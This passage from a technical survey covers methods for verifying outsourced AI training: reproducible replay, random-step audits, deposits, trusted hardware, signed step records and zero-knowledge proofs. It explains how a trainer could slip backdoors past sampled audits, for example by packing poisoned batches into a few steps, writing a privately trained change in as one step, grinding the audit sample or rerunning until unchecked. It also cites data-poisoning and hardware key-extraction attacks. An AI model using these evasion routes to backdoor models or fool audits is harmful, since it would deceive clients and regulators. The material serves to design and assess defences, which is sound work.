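Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B in the longest run designed for replay on different types of GPU. The run combined 8-bit integers with BF16 and took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as BF16 training. The design is meant to let auditors follow the original 48-GPU order on any number of devices, but Rhyner and colleagues point out that all the published replays used 48 GPUs.

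CertiSum doesn't need an agreed order of addition because the GPUs exchange exact partial sums and round only the final total. The software also keeps the blocks of 32 numbers the same in every layout, since different blocks would have different scales. In the 200-step experiments on Qwen3-8B, the complete training states were identical on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. They also stayed identical on the MI350X when Rhyner and colleagues changed the data, tensor or context parallelism.

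Even with exact addition, mixture-of-experts runs with different layouts will match only if the declared procedure sets each expert's token limits independently of the number of machines.

| Method | Extra time | Where the bits match | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps (2025) | 67–374% for training Llama with one billion weights | Different GPU types | Fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights on one GPU |
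| RepOps in Gensyn's current software | No figure given | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and CPUs | Inference with 72 billion weights |
| Batch-invariant kernels | 34–62% in the tests above | One GPU type, any batch size | Inference with eight billion weights |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | "Minimal", no overall figure | No claim beyond one GPU type | Training of a frontier model |
| Open replacement for cuBLAS | 8–79% for large products | Same GPU type as the original | Single matrix products |
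| Hawkeye | None for the trainer, over 100,000 times slower for the checker | CPU and three generations of NVIDIA GPU | Single matrix products |
| OPEN-1B | 420–580% | Different GPU types | 80,957 steps, 1.6 billion weights, 48 GPUs |
| CertiSum | 12–77% over ordinary MXFP4 | AMD and NVIDIA, different parallel layouts | 200 steps, eight billion weights |

Most of these methods work only if the trainer adopts them before the run starts. A client who later doubts a run that used ordinary kernels can still check it with Hawkeye or the cuBLAS replacement, provided the trainer avoided atomic additions and recorded the GPU type and software versions.

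## Checking a random sample of steps, and paying for honesty

Replaying a whole training run takes about as much computation as the run itself, even when the arithmetic is perfectly reproducible. An auditor can avoid most of that computation by replaying only a random sample of steps. This works well against a trainer who skips work, but poorly against one who plants a backdoor, because a backdoor may need only a few corrupt steps.

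### The chance of hitting a corrupt step

Suppose a run has $N$ steps, of which $k$ are corrupt, and the auditor replays $q$ different steps chosen at random. Assume that replaying a corrupt step always exposes it. There are $\binom{N}{q}$ equally likely samples, and $\binom{N-k}{q}$ of them contain no corrupt step. The chance of catching the trainer is therefore

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{q}}{\binom{N}{q}} \approx 1 - e^{-qk/N}$$

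The approximation is good when the sample and the corrupt steps are both small parts of the run. When the auditor samples 100 of 10,000 steps, the chance of catching at least one corrupt step is 1% if one step is corrupt, 64% if 100 are, and 99% if about 460 are.

The count $k$ includes only steps that the trainer computed wrongly, not later steps computed correctly from a damaged state. A single corrupt step is therefore hard to find by sampling. Xia and colleagues calculate that in a run of 200 steps, the auditor would have to check 180 to find it with 90% probability.

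### Drawing the sample after the commitment

The trainer has to commit to the whole record before the sample is drawn, or it could compute the 100 sampled steps honestly and cheat on the other 9,900.

The trainer could also manipulate the sample if the parties derived it from the trainer's own commitment. It could change one of the random values mixed into the hashes, check the resulting sample, and repeat until the sample missed every corrupt step. With 460 corrupt steps, about one sample in 114 misses them all, so this would take some hashing but no further training.

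Xia et al. and Su et al. prevent this by mixing in a public random value that appears only after the trainer commits. The value can come from a randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers. The protocol must also stop the trainer from submitting several commitments and keeping the luckiest one.

### How few steps a backdoor needs

A trainer who wants to save 5% of the computation has to skip about 5% of the steps. In a run of 10,000 steps, that is 500 steps, and a verifier who checks 100 steps at random has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of them. The same sample size works about equally well for a run of a million steps, because the number of skipped steps grows in proportion to the length of the run.

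A backdoor, by contrast, takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included a few poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

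If each of the 250 documents falls in a different step, checking a random sample of 100 steps catches the attack 92% of the time in a run of 10,000 steps. The detection rate drops to 22% for 100,000 steps and 2.5% for a million.

The attacker can do better by packing the poison into fewer steps. Souly and colleagues also trained a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights on fully poisoned batches of 1,024 samples, with a trigger meant to make it switch from English to German. Four batches were enough for a strong backdoor, whether the model was a quarter of the way through its training or almost finished. In a follow-up with five poisoned batches near the end of the run, clean training weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it.

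Packing requires more poisoned samples, about 4,100 in this case. In a related test, the attack also needed more poisoned samples when they made up a higher proportion of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. That limits how far an attacker can pack poisoned data. A cheating trainer can generate as many poisoned samples as it likes, but it needs to keep the number of corrupt steps low.

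Besides changing the data, the trainer could train a backdoored model in private for thousands of steps, then record the total change in the weights as a single step. An auditor who measured every update might notice the jump, but one who checked a random sample of steps would be no more likely to catch it than any other single corrupt step.

| What the trainer does in a run of 10,000 steps | Corrupt steps | Chance that a sample of 100 catches it |
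|---|---|---|
| Skips 5% of the updates | 500 | 99.4% |
| Puts 250 poisoned documents in separate steps | 250 | 92.1% |
| Skips 1% of the updates | 100 | 63.6% |
| Uses four fully poisoned batches | 4 | 3.9% |
| Writes a backdoor into the weights in one step | 1 | 1% |

Fine-tuning runs are shorter, but packing the poison into a few steps helps the attacker there too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. With 10,000 examples in batches of 32, the run has 313 steps. If 100 poisoned examples are scattered at random, they affect about 86 steps, and an audit of 16 steps (5% of the run) finds at least one of these 99.5% of the time. Putting the poison at the end also worked, provided the learning rate stayed constant. In that case, the poisoned examples were mixed with 100 clean refusals and filled about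 seven steps, and the same audit would find at least one of these only 31% of the time.

Long replay intervals save storage but make poisoned steps even easier to hide. Suppose a run of a million steps is divided into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and the auditor replays 25 of them. If 250 poisoned steps are scattered at random, they affect about 197 intervals, and the audit is practically certain to find one. But if the attacker puts all 250 in a single interval, the audit has only a 5% chance of replaying it. If the auditor instead replayed the same number of steps, each chosen at random, it would almost certainly catch the attack in both cases.

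Refereed delegation doesn't have this weakness, because one honest trainer is enough to expose even a single corrupt step. It requires a full extra run, whereas checking a 1% sample takes about 1% of the computation of a run. But to have a 99% chance of finding a single corrupt step, the auditor must replay 99% of the run, so sampling then saves almost no computation.

### Looking where something seems wrong

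An auditor might need fewer replays if it concentrates on suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues use the trainer's committed log to rank steps by the change in loss and the size of the update. They draw about 80% of the sample from the top 15% of this ranking and the rest from the remaining steps.

They tested the idea on 200-step fine-tuning runs with five corrupt steps. When the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate in those steps, 19 samples gave a 90% chance of selecting at least one of them, compared with 74 for a purely random sample. When the trainer had skipped the updates, the ranking was often misleading, and the auditor needed 92 samples in two of three runs and 33 in the other.

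These sample sizes were calculated with knowledge of which steps were corrupt, which a real auditor doesn't have. A trainer planting a backdoor would also know the ranking rule and could try to make the poisoned steps look ordinary. The ranking therefore seems more useful against a clumsy cheater than a careful one.

Sampling also saves less time than it would if the auditor replayed only the sampled steps, because each replay has to start from a stored checkpoint. In one audit, Xia and colleagues sampled ten of 100 steps, with checkpoints five steps apart. The auditor found a false log entry at the eighth sampled step and stopped. By then it had replayed 34 steps and used 145 seconds, about 40% of the training time. Liu and Sharma (2026), who also replay randomly chosen steps in *Training Witnesses*, similarly object that a probabilistic audit by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026) requires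 resource-intensive checkpointing and replay.

### When honesty pays

An audit that usually misses a corrupt step can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the trainer pays a deposit before the job and loses both the deposit and the payment if the audit rejects any sampled interval. Let

- $R$ be the payment for the job and $D$ the deposit;
- $C$ be the cost of honest training and $S$ the part of it that cheating saves;
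- $V$ be the private value of a successful backdoor to the trainer;
- $p$ be the chance that the audit catches the cheating;
- $f$ be the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest trainer.

The expected profits are

$$\text{honest: } (1-f)R - C - fD$$

$$\text{cheating: } (1-p)(R+V) - (C-S) - pD$$

Honesty is more profitable if

$$(p-f)(R+D) > S + (1-p)V$$

If $p$ is greater than $f$, the deposit therefore has to satisfy

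$$D > \frac{S + (1-p)V}{p-f} - R$$

If $p$ is no greater than $f$, no deposit will work, because honest trainers lose it at least as often as cheats do. A tolerance check could cause this. Su and colleagues assume that an audit wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest jobs. But at the worst rate in their transfer tests, an audit of 25 intervals would reject 24% of honest trainers and catch a single corrupt interval out of 500 only 5% of the time.

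### What OVIG's audits and deposits cost

Su and colleagues estimated costs for fine-tuning one weight matrix of Qwen3-4B for a million steps, with a committee of five replaying the sampled intervals.

| Share audited | Steps per interval | Extra computation | Committee's cost | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 3.1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | 1 | 1,547% | $235.40 | $722 |
| 5% | 500 | 16.7% | $6.54 | $493 |
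| 5% | 2,000 | 14.3% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 28.4% | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | 2,000 | 42.4% | $18.60 | $181 |

Checking one-step intervals takes so much work because the committee has to load and authenticate new states for every step. Intervals of 2,000 steps also reduce the trainer's storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB, and the data sent to each committee member in a 5% audit from 8.8 TiB to 4.5 GiB. These figures are for a single matrix and an optimizer without running averages. For a model with eight billion trainable weights, trained with Adam, storing the same number of states (501) would take about 48 terabytes.

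The overhead of 14.3% looks too low, because five members who each replay 5% of the run repeat a quarter of it between them. The deposits in the table are almost exactly $24.34 divided by the audited share, plus the committee's cost, which suggests that the training cost about $24.34. The committee's cost of $6.20 is also about a quarter of that.

The deposits are apparently based on the odd assumptions that a cheating trainer saves the entire cost of training while corrupting only one interval, and gains nothing from the backdoor. A trainer who skips only one of 500 intervals saves about five cents. One who skips 50 saves $2.43, and a 5% audit catches this 93% of the time. Withholding a payment of $25 would deter both, without any deposit.

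The deposits are far too small to deter backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a loan classifier whose trainer can sell approvals to applicants. If 1,000 applicants pay $100 each, the backdoor is worth $100,000. The table gives the deposit needed when the trainer corrupts one interval, with $S$ = $24.34 and $f$ = 0.5%. It leaves out the payment $R$, which would reduce each figure slightly, and the committee's cost.

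| Value of the backdoor to the trainer | 5% audited | 50% audited | 99% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $541 | $49 | $25 |
| $10,000 | $212,000 | $10,200 | $126 |
| $100,000 | $2.1 million | $101,000 | $1,040 |
| $1 million | $21 million | $1.0 million | $10,200 |

An honest trainer is unlikely to accept a $2.1 million deposit for a $24 job. A 0.5% chance of losing it to a false rejection is an expected loss of over $10,500, which the client would have to cover in the price. Having all five committee members replay the entire run would cost only about $122. Sampling with a deposit makes sense if the main danger is skipped work. If a backdoor would be worth much more than the training cost, the client should have someone replay everything.

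Deposits also deter only attackers motivated by money. A government that wants a backdoor in a foreign company's model may regard a lost deposit as an ordinary expense.

### Why checkers stop checking

The calculations so far assume the auditors check the work. But if audits deter cheating, auditors will almost never find any, and they can save money by approving everything without checking it. Once trainers realise this, cheating becomes profitable again. Teutsch and Reitwießner call this the Verifier's Dilemma and say it caused a split in the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

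Paying a fee for each check doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor can collect the fee without checking. OVIG's committee has this weakness, because three lazy members out of five would approve a fraudulent run as reliably as three corrupt ones.

A bounty for finding fraud gives checkers a reason to look carefully, but only if they expect to find something. If a check costs $c$, the bounty is $B$ and a share $x$ of jobs is fraudulent, checking pays only when

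$$xB > c$$

Suppose the checker re-runs a whole $24.34 job and receives the $493 deposit as a bounty if it finds fraud. It loses money on average unless at least 4.9% of jobs are fraudulent. A larger bounty lowers that threshold, but never to zero.

Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore have Truebit force Solvers to submit wrong results at random times. Truebit pays a Solver for submitting the forced error and would penalise a correct result. A Verifier who finds the error wins a large prize, so checking can pay even when nobody cheats. The forced errors have to look random to Verifiers, and Solvers must have no reason to reveal them early. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these prizes Truebit's "Achilles' heel", since people will look for ways to win them without checking.

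Planted errors don't make checking cheaper. If one job in 100 contains a planted error and a check costs $24.34, the prize has to exceed $2,434, so the average prize money per job is more than the cost of one full check. Planting an error in a training run would also spoil the client's model, so the trainer would have to produce a correct one as well.

A client who has hired an auditor and uses reproducible arithmetic can more simply give the auditor the starting state and the data for an interval but keep the trainer's final hash secret. The auditor then has to return its own hash, which it can't guess without doing the computation. This fails if the trainer secretly tells the auditor the hash, but it removes the temptation to approve everything without checking.

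### Paying challengers without inviting false challenges

In open systems, where anyone can dispute a result, a successful challenger can be paid from the cheating trainer's deposit but shouldn't receive all of it. Otherwise, a trainer who expects to be caught could challenge itself under another name and get its money back. Part of the deposit could go to the client instead.

Challengers need to pay a deposit too, because a false challenge causes harm. In the example of refereed delegation with 20 checkpoints per level, each dispute forces an honest trainer to re-run about 5% of the job. An attacker willing to lose several deposits could start one dispute after another and delay the delivery of a correct model for weeks.

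BoLD, a dispute protocol published in 2024 for the Arbitrum rollup, addresses such delay attacks by putting all competing claims into one contest with a time limit. An attacker who adds more false claims has to pay more deposits but can't extend the delay beyond that limit. A protocol for training disputes would need a much longer limit than one for blockchain transactions, because the honest party may have to repeat hours of GPU work before answering.

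## Hardware attestation, signed training records and cryptographic proofs

The checks described so far need someone other than the trainer to repeat at least part of the training. The trainer's machine can also produce evidence as it trains, either signatures from a protected chip or program, or a mathematical proof. The client then doesn't need an auditor with suitable hardware, but has to trust other things instead.

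### Training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that shields a running program from everyone else with access to the machine, including its owner. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe what the client gets from it: a certificate that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. For training, the protected area has to include a CPU, which runs the training script, and one or more GPUs. A run goes roughly like this:

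1. The trainer starts the chips in protected mode. The CPU encrypts the memory that holds the training script, and the GPU blocks the rest of the computer from reading its memory. Data travel between the two in encrypted form.
2. As the software loads, the hardware hashes it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The client sends a fresh random number. Each chip puts the number and its measurements into a report and signs the report with a private key whose public half the chip's maker has certified. The random number stops the trainer from reusing an old report.
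4. The client checks the signatures against the makers' certificates, makes sure that the makers haven't revoked the keys, and compares the measurements with the hashes of the software it ordered.
5. The client sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
6. After the last training step, the program signs a hash of the final weights, together with hashes of the data and settings it used.

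The hashes in step 6 are needed because the measurements cover only the software. If the program reads the learning rate from a file on the trainer's disk, the trainer can edit that file without changing any measurement.

Hardware attestation doesn't require anyone to repeat the computation, so the trainer can keep atomic additions, autotuning and its fastest kernels, even though two honest runs would then end in different weights. The data also stay hidden from the trainer. However, a defective GPU can pass attestation, because the report identifies the program that ran but doesn't show that the chip did the arithmetic correctly.

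### What the client still has to trust

A forger without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid signature, so the certificate is as reliable as the chip, the key and the measured program.

The client has to trust the chip makers, who design the hardware and certify its keys. A maker, or a government with power over it, could certify a key for a chip with no real protections. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) calls this a serious problem for international agreements, because only a handful of companies produce the hardware. It estimates that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

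The measured software can also be unsafe. A hash identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless, so someone has to read the code, which may include closed-source libraries such as cuBLAS. The measurement also stays the same if a bug lets the trainer inject commands after the program has loaded. Su and colleagues add that trusted hardware running optimised AI software can still be vulnerable to attacks through the chip's internal design or the host computer.

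Physical access is probably the greatest weakness for outsourced training. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. With access to the machine and equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret attestation keys, which let them produce reports that passed verification even though the protection was gone. They also used the keys to undermine NVIDIA's protected mode, which relies on the CPU's report as well as the GPU's. Two attacks published earlier that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory.

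Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears other customers or remote hackers. In outsourced training, however, the untrusted party may own the building where the hardware is kept. A client can reduce this risk by requiring the trainer to rent protected GPUs from an independent cloud provider, so that the trainer, which has a motive to cheat, has no physical access to the hardware.

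### Why several protected GPUs are slow

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data, because the hardware must encrypt whatever leaves the GPU and its attached memory. This matters little for a job that fits on one GPU, but in data-parallel training the GPUs exchange gradients at every step. In the common ring method, four GPUs pass pieces of the gradient around in six rounds, three to add them up and three to distribute the totals. In each round, every GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts and authenticates the piece it receives.

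*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that with four protected GPUs, a training step took on average about eight times as long as without protection, and over 40 times as long for the worst-affected model. NVIDIA says that its newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware and run almost as fast in protected mode as outside it. If that holds for large training runs, protected hardware will slow training much less than reproducible arithmetic usually does.

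### A signed record of every step

Training Witnesses, the system by Liu and Sharma, relies on a protected program instead of a protected chip. The program runs beside the training code on the trainer's machine and writes a chain of signed records, one for each step:

1. Before the step, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the batch.
2. The GPU performs the step, and the program records a fingerprint and a hash of the new state.
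3. The program computes a pseudorandom number from these entries and the previous record. The number selects about 1% of all steps for replay.
4. If it has selected the step, the program restores the earlier state, runs the agreed computation again on the same machine, and compares the fingerprint, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It adds a hash of the previous record, signs the new record and replaces its signing key.

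A one-way function generates each new key from the previous one, so a trainer who steals the current key can't recover earlier keys and re-sign earlier records.

The client gets the chain and checks the signatures, the outcome of the replays, and whether each step starts from the state where the previous one ended. It also checks that the delivered weights match a hash on the chain. This takes one CPU core and an amount of memory that doesn't grow with the chain. The records include hashes of short stretches of the training text, so the client can search them for a passage that should or shouldn't have been in the data.

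The program decides right after each step whether to replay it, so the trainer doesn't have to store thousands of checkpoints for a later audit. In the largest test, a language model with 2.02 billion weights trained on two H100 GPUs. The system increased training time by a factor of at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11. Replaying 1% of the steps can account for only a small part of that. On a smaller model, most of the extra time went into copying the optimizer's state to main memory and writing the records.

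Replaying on the same machine avoids most mismatches between honest runs because the GPU, libraries, batch size and parallel layout stay the same. The program also saves the compiled training step and reuses it in the replay. The trainer still needs kernels that produce the same bits both times, so atomic additions remain a problem. A chip that occasionally miscalculates could also make an honest trainer fail the check, while a permanent fault may produce the same wrong result both times and pass.

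Restoring the earlier state is another source of rounding error. To save memory, the program recovers the old weights by subtracting the latest update from the new weights instead of storing the old ones. In floating-point arithmetic, $(w + \Delta) - \Delta$ doesn't always equal $w$. If a weight of 0.00001 receives an update of 0.001, FP32 stores the sum with fewer decimal places than the original weight had, and subtracting the update can't restore the lost digits. An exact replay would need some other way to recover them.

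### What a low-rank fingerprint can miss

Hashing billions of weights at every step would take too long, so the program first compresses them. Let $w$ be one row of a weight matrix, with $n$ entries, and $Q$ a fixed matrix with $n$ rows and only $l$ columns. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The fingerprint of the row is

$$r = wQ$$

which has $l$ numbers instead of $n$. The program hashes these fingerprints for all rows and matrices into one value.

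If a row has two weights and $Q$ has the single column (0.6, 0.8), the fingerprint is $0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2$. Changing only one weight always changes the fingerprint. But if the trainer adds 4 to $w_1$ and subtracts 3 from $w_2$, the fingerprint stays the same, because $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0$.

In general, a change $\delta$ is invisible if $\delta Q = 0$. Liu and Sharma prove that for a randomly chosen $Q$, an invisible change must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in every row it affects. The program also compares one random weight during a replay because this comparison is more likely to find an invisible change that alters more weights.

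The resulting guarantee is very weak for a large model. If $p$ is the share of steps replayed, $G$ the smallest number of weights that a hidden change must touch and $M$ the number of weights in the model, then

$$P(\text{detect one corrupt step}) \ge p\,\frac{G}{M}$$

If the fingerprint keeps 41 numbers per row and the trainer changes a single row in the model with 2.02 billion weights, $G$ is 42. With $p$ = 1%, the guaranteed chance of detection is then about 1 in 5 billion. Comparing all the weights in each replay would raise that chance to 1%, but the machine would probably need more memory to hold both versions of the weights.

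In experiments, the fingerprint did much better than this worst case. Liu and Sharma tried to change the outputs of a model with 100 million weights on chosen texts while preserving its behaviour on the training data. They restricted the changes to directions that $Q$ doesn't detect. In exact arithmetic, the fingerprint would then have stayed the same, but it differed by more than the tolerance in every attempt they plotted, presumably because the large changes caused rounding errors. An attacker who computed the changes at higher precision might alter the fingerprint less.

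### How many corrupt steps the replays find

Training on undeclared data changes most of the weights and the optimizer's averages, so replaying the affected step should expose it. With 1% of steps replayed, the system almost always detected insertions, removals and substitutions of training text that were spread uniformly over the run and large enough to matter as poisoning. The signed chain reduces the work of sampling steps, but the replays would still usually miss poisoning concentrated in a few steps.

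A cheating trainer also learns at once whether the program has selected a corrupt step, and could then abort the run and start again. The client must therefore register each run in advance and count an aborted run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that retrying is impractical because a cheat would need about 100 full runs to evade the checks once. That is true if about 460 steps are corrupt, but if only four are, the first attempt evades the checks 96% of the time. The client therefore needs the registration rule, even though it penalizes honest trainers when their long runs crash.

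### Whether the trainer can forge the record

The whole chain depends on a secret signing key inside a program that the trainer runs. The program hides the key with white-box cryptography, which scrambles the code so that the trainer can't extract the key even though it can read and execute every instruction. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, copy its code into another program or modify the program unnoticed, and they call this an engineering assumption.

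The evidence for this assumption is thin. An AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 received the software and instructions to produce a false but valid record, and failed after eight hours. The researchers didn't commission a professional security audit and don't claim that the protection is complete. Hiding a key in this way has also failed before. In 2004, other cryptographers showed how to extract the key from a 2003 design that the researchers cite.

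The threat model assumes the trainer has full user-level control, but a company that owns its servers also controls the operating system and GPU driver, and could try to use them to feed the program false results. The program also protects the shared Python software only on a best-effort basis. Anyone who extracts the root key can sign records of training runs that never took place, without tampering with any hardware.

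The secure alternative is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly. The formal security argument assumes something like a zkVM instead of the hidden key. All the published speed measurements, including the factor of 1.19, use the faster but less secure obfuscated program, and there are no timings for a version with a zkVM.

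For now, Training Witnesses seems well suited to its first application, a public leaderboard where researchers document how they trained their models, because the reward for breaking it there is small. But a client who fears a backdoor worth millions of dollars would be relying on an obfuscated program to withstand a well-funded attacker.

### Proving the arithmetic

To prove training cryptographically, the trainer commits to the data and weights, performs a training step, and computes a short proof that the new weights follow from the old ones. This method needs neither a secret key on the trainer's machine nor an honest second trainer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the client learns nothing about the private inputs except that the claim is true.

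Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which suits matrix multiplication because every entry of a matrix product is a sum. Suppose the trainer claims that 4,096 products add up to $v$. The parties number the products in binary, with 12 digits each, and describe them by a polynomial $g$ whose value at each number is the corresponding product:

$$v = \sum_{b_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{b_{12} \in \{0,1\}} g(b_1, \dots, b_{12})$$

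The trainer sums over every digit except the first, which gives a short polynomial $g_1(X)$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = v$, picks a random number $r_1$, and asks the trainer to prove in the same way that $g_1(r_1)$ is correct. Each round removes one digit, so after 12 rounds only one value of $g$ is left to check against the committed matrices.

If $v$ is wrong, the trainer has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so they almost certainly differ at a random number drawn from a huge range. The trainer then has to defend another false claim in the next round, and so on until the last value fails the check.

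The equations in a cryptographic proof must hold exactly, so they can't use ordinary rounded sums. Most systems therefore convert the model to integers and compute modulo a large prime. The proof then covers this integer version of the training, not the BF16 computation a GPU would normally run.

### What proofs of training cost in 2026

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, an early system for deep networks. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with ten million weights and a batch of 16 images. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take 15 days. The verifier needed about a tenth of a second, however long the training had been. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, possibly from a later version of the Kaizen paper.

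Another early system, *zkDL* (2023), took less than a second to prove each update for a network of about the same size. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kaizen's, because the networks differ and Kaizen combines the proofs of all steps into one short proof.

More recent systems handle much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, in which most of the weights stay fixed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that VeriLoRA needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a single GPU would take 29 days to prove a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps and less than an hour to train it.

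*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is faster, taking 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but Xia and colleagues list no model size for it. Its proof fails if the trainer swaps in an unapproved example, skips an update or changes a setting. The proof covers every step, so it would also expose a backdoor planted in a single step, which sampling usually misses.

Memory is another obstacle, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. Proving one LoRA step for a model with seven billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. Xia and colleagues found that 40 gigabytes were not enough for a model with 13 billion weights, but 80 were.

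In the method of Liang and colleagues, the trainer proves how well the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training itself. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses test texts, then proves what error the committed model makes on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and texts of 512 tokens, and this time does not depend on the length of the training run. The method could expose a trainer who stopped early and delivered a weak model, but a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's texts included the backdoor's trigger.

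### A plan for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that cryptographic proofs could become practical even for training runs that cost $100 million. An earlier analysis had estimated that a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Their design avoids most of that added cost by proving only small random samples of the computation.

The trainer commits to the architecture, data and starting weights. During the run, it publishes Merkle roots over intermediate results from every layer, while a device installed by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks a step and some entries of a tensor. The trainer repeats that step on its GPUs and passes the values to a zkVM, which proves that they match the published roots and that the selected entries follow from their inputs. Special circuits reproduce BF16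 and FP32 rounding, so the proof applies to the arithmetic the GPU performs.

Without the network device, a trainer could publish consistent roots for a computation that never took place. Using the device means the scheme doesn't rest on mathematics alone, because the auditor needs access to the data centre or has to trust signed reports from network cards. The device also can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine.

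For each tensor, the auditor would check 4,605 random entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

If only 0.01% are wrong, the same sample misses them 63% of the time, even when the auditor picks the right tensor in the right step. The design therefore fits its main purpose of showing regulators how much computation a run used and what kind of training it was, but it is less suited to finding a small, deliberate change to the weights.

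Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of about 2–10% for the trainer of a model with 405 billion weights, mostly from deterministic kernels. The estimate leaves out tensor parallelism, where their current deterministic options lose 64–89% of the bandwidth between GPUs. It also covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, and only models without expert routing. The trainer would keep the weights from the last 100 steps, which take 81 terabytes. Proving an optimizer update also requires Adam's averages, and storing these in 32 bits for the same steps would add 324 terabytes.

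Nobody has built the system yet. Its designers expect a proof of concept in about three years and list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights, which they say nobody has demonstrated. Kaizen and VeriLoRA have both produced such proofs in integer arithmetic, so their claim can only be true of the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic.

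*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a more cautious approach. It proposes recording network traffic and re-executing random samples on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option for when they mature.

| Method | What the client has to trust | Overhead | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
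| Protected GPUs | Chip makers, secret keys, physical security and the measured code | About 8 times the step time on average with four GPUs; NVIDIA says almost none on Blackwell | Four GPUs in the test above |
| Training Witnesses | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | 2.02 billion weights |
| Kaizen | Cryptographic assumptions | 22 minutes per step | 10 million weights |
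| VeriLoRA | Cryptographic assumptions | About 1,000 times the step time | 13 billion weights, single LoRA steps |
| zkLLMPoT | Cryptographic assumptions, and the auditor's choice of test texts | 131 seconds per audit for the main operations | 13 billion weights, finished model only |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Cryptographic assumptions, the network device and random sampling | Estimated 2–10% for the trainer, plus the proofs | None; planned for 405 billion weights |

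## Backdoors that survive a perfect replay

A model can still have a backdoor even if an auditor replays the whole training run and every bit matches. The replay reuses the declared data, starting weights, code and random numbers without checking them, so any backdoor they cause will appear in the auditor's copy too. A trigger can also depend on the GPU that later runs the model, and someone can swap the model after the audit.

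### Poisoned data in the declared procedure

Replay, refereed delegation, attestation and cryptographic proofs all miss poisoned examples in the declared dataset, because a trainer who uses those examples is following the instructions. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, so the client is unlikely to find them by reading a sample.

When the client supplies the data, the poison may come from a data vendor or a website that the client copied, and the client has to check these sources before the run. If the model later misbehaves, the commitment to the dataset lets the client search exactly the data that went into it and lets the trainer show that the poison was there from the start.

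A trainer that supplies the data can poison it, declare the poisoned dataset and still pass every audit. A client with no data of its own should probably choose a public dataset that other people have examined, or pay someone other than the trainer to assemble one.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a trigger rule installed only through the labels of poisoned examples can be reconstructed. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to tell triggers from ordinary inputs, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working trigger detector.

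Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the attacker's secret key was easy to learn from examples, and both did no better than chance when learning the key was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

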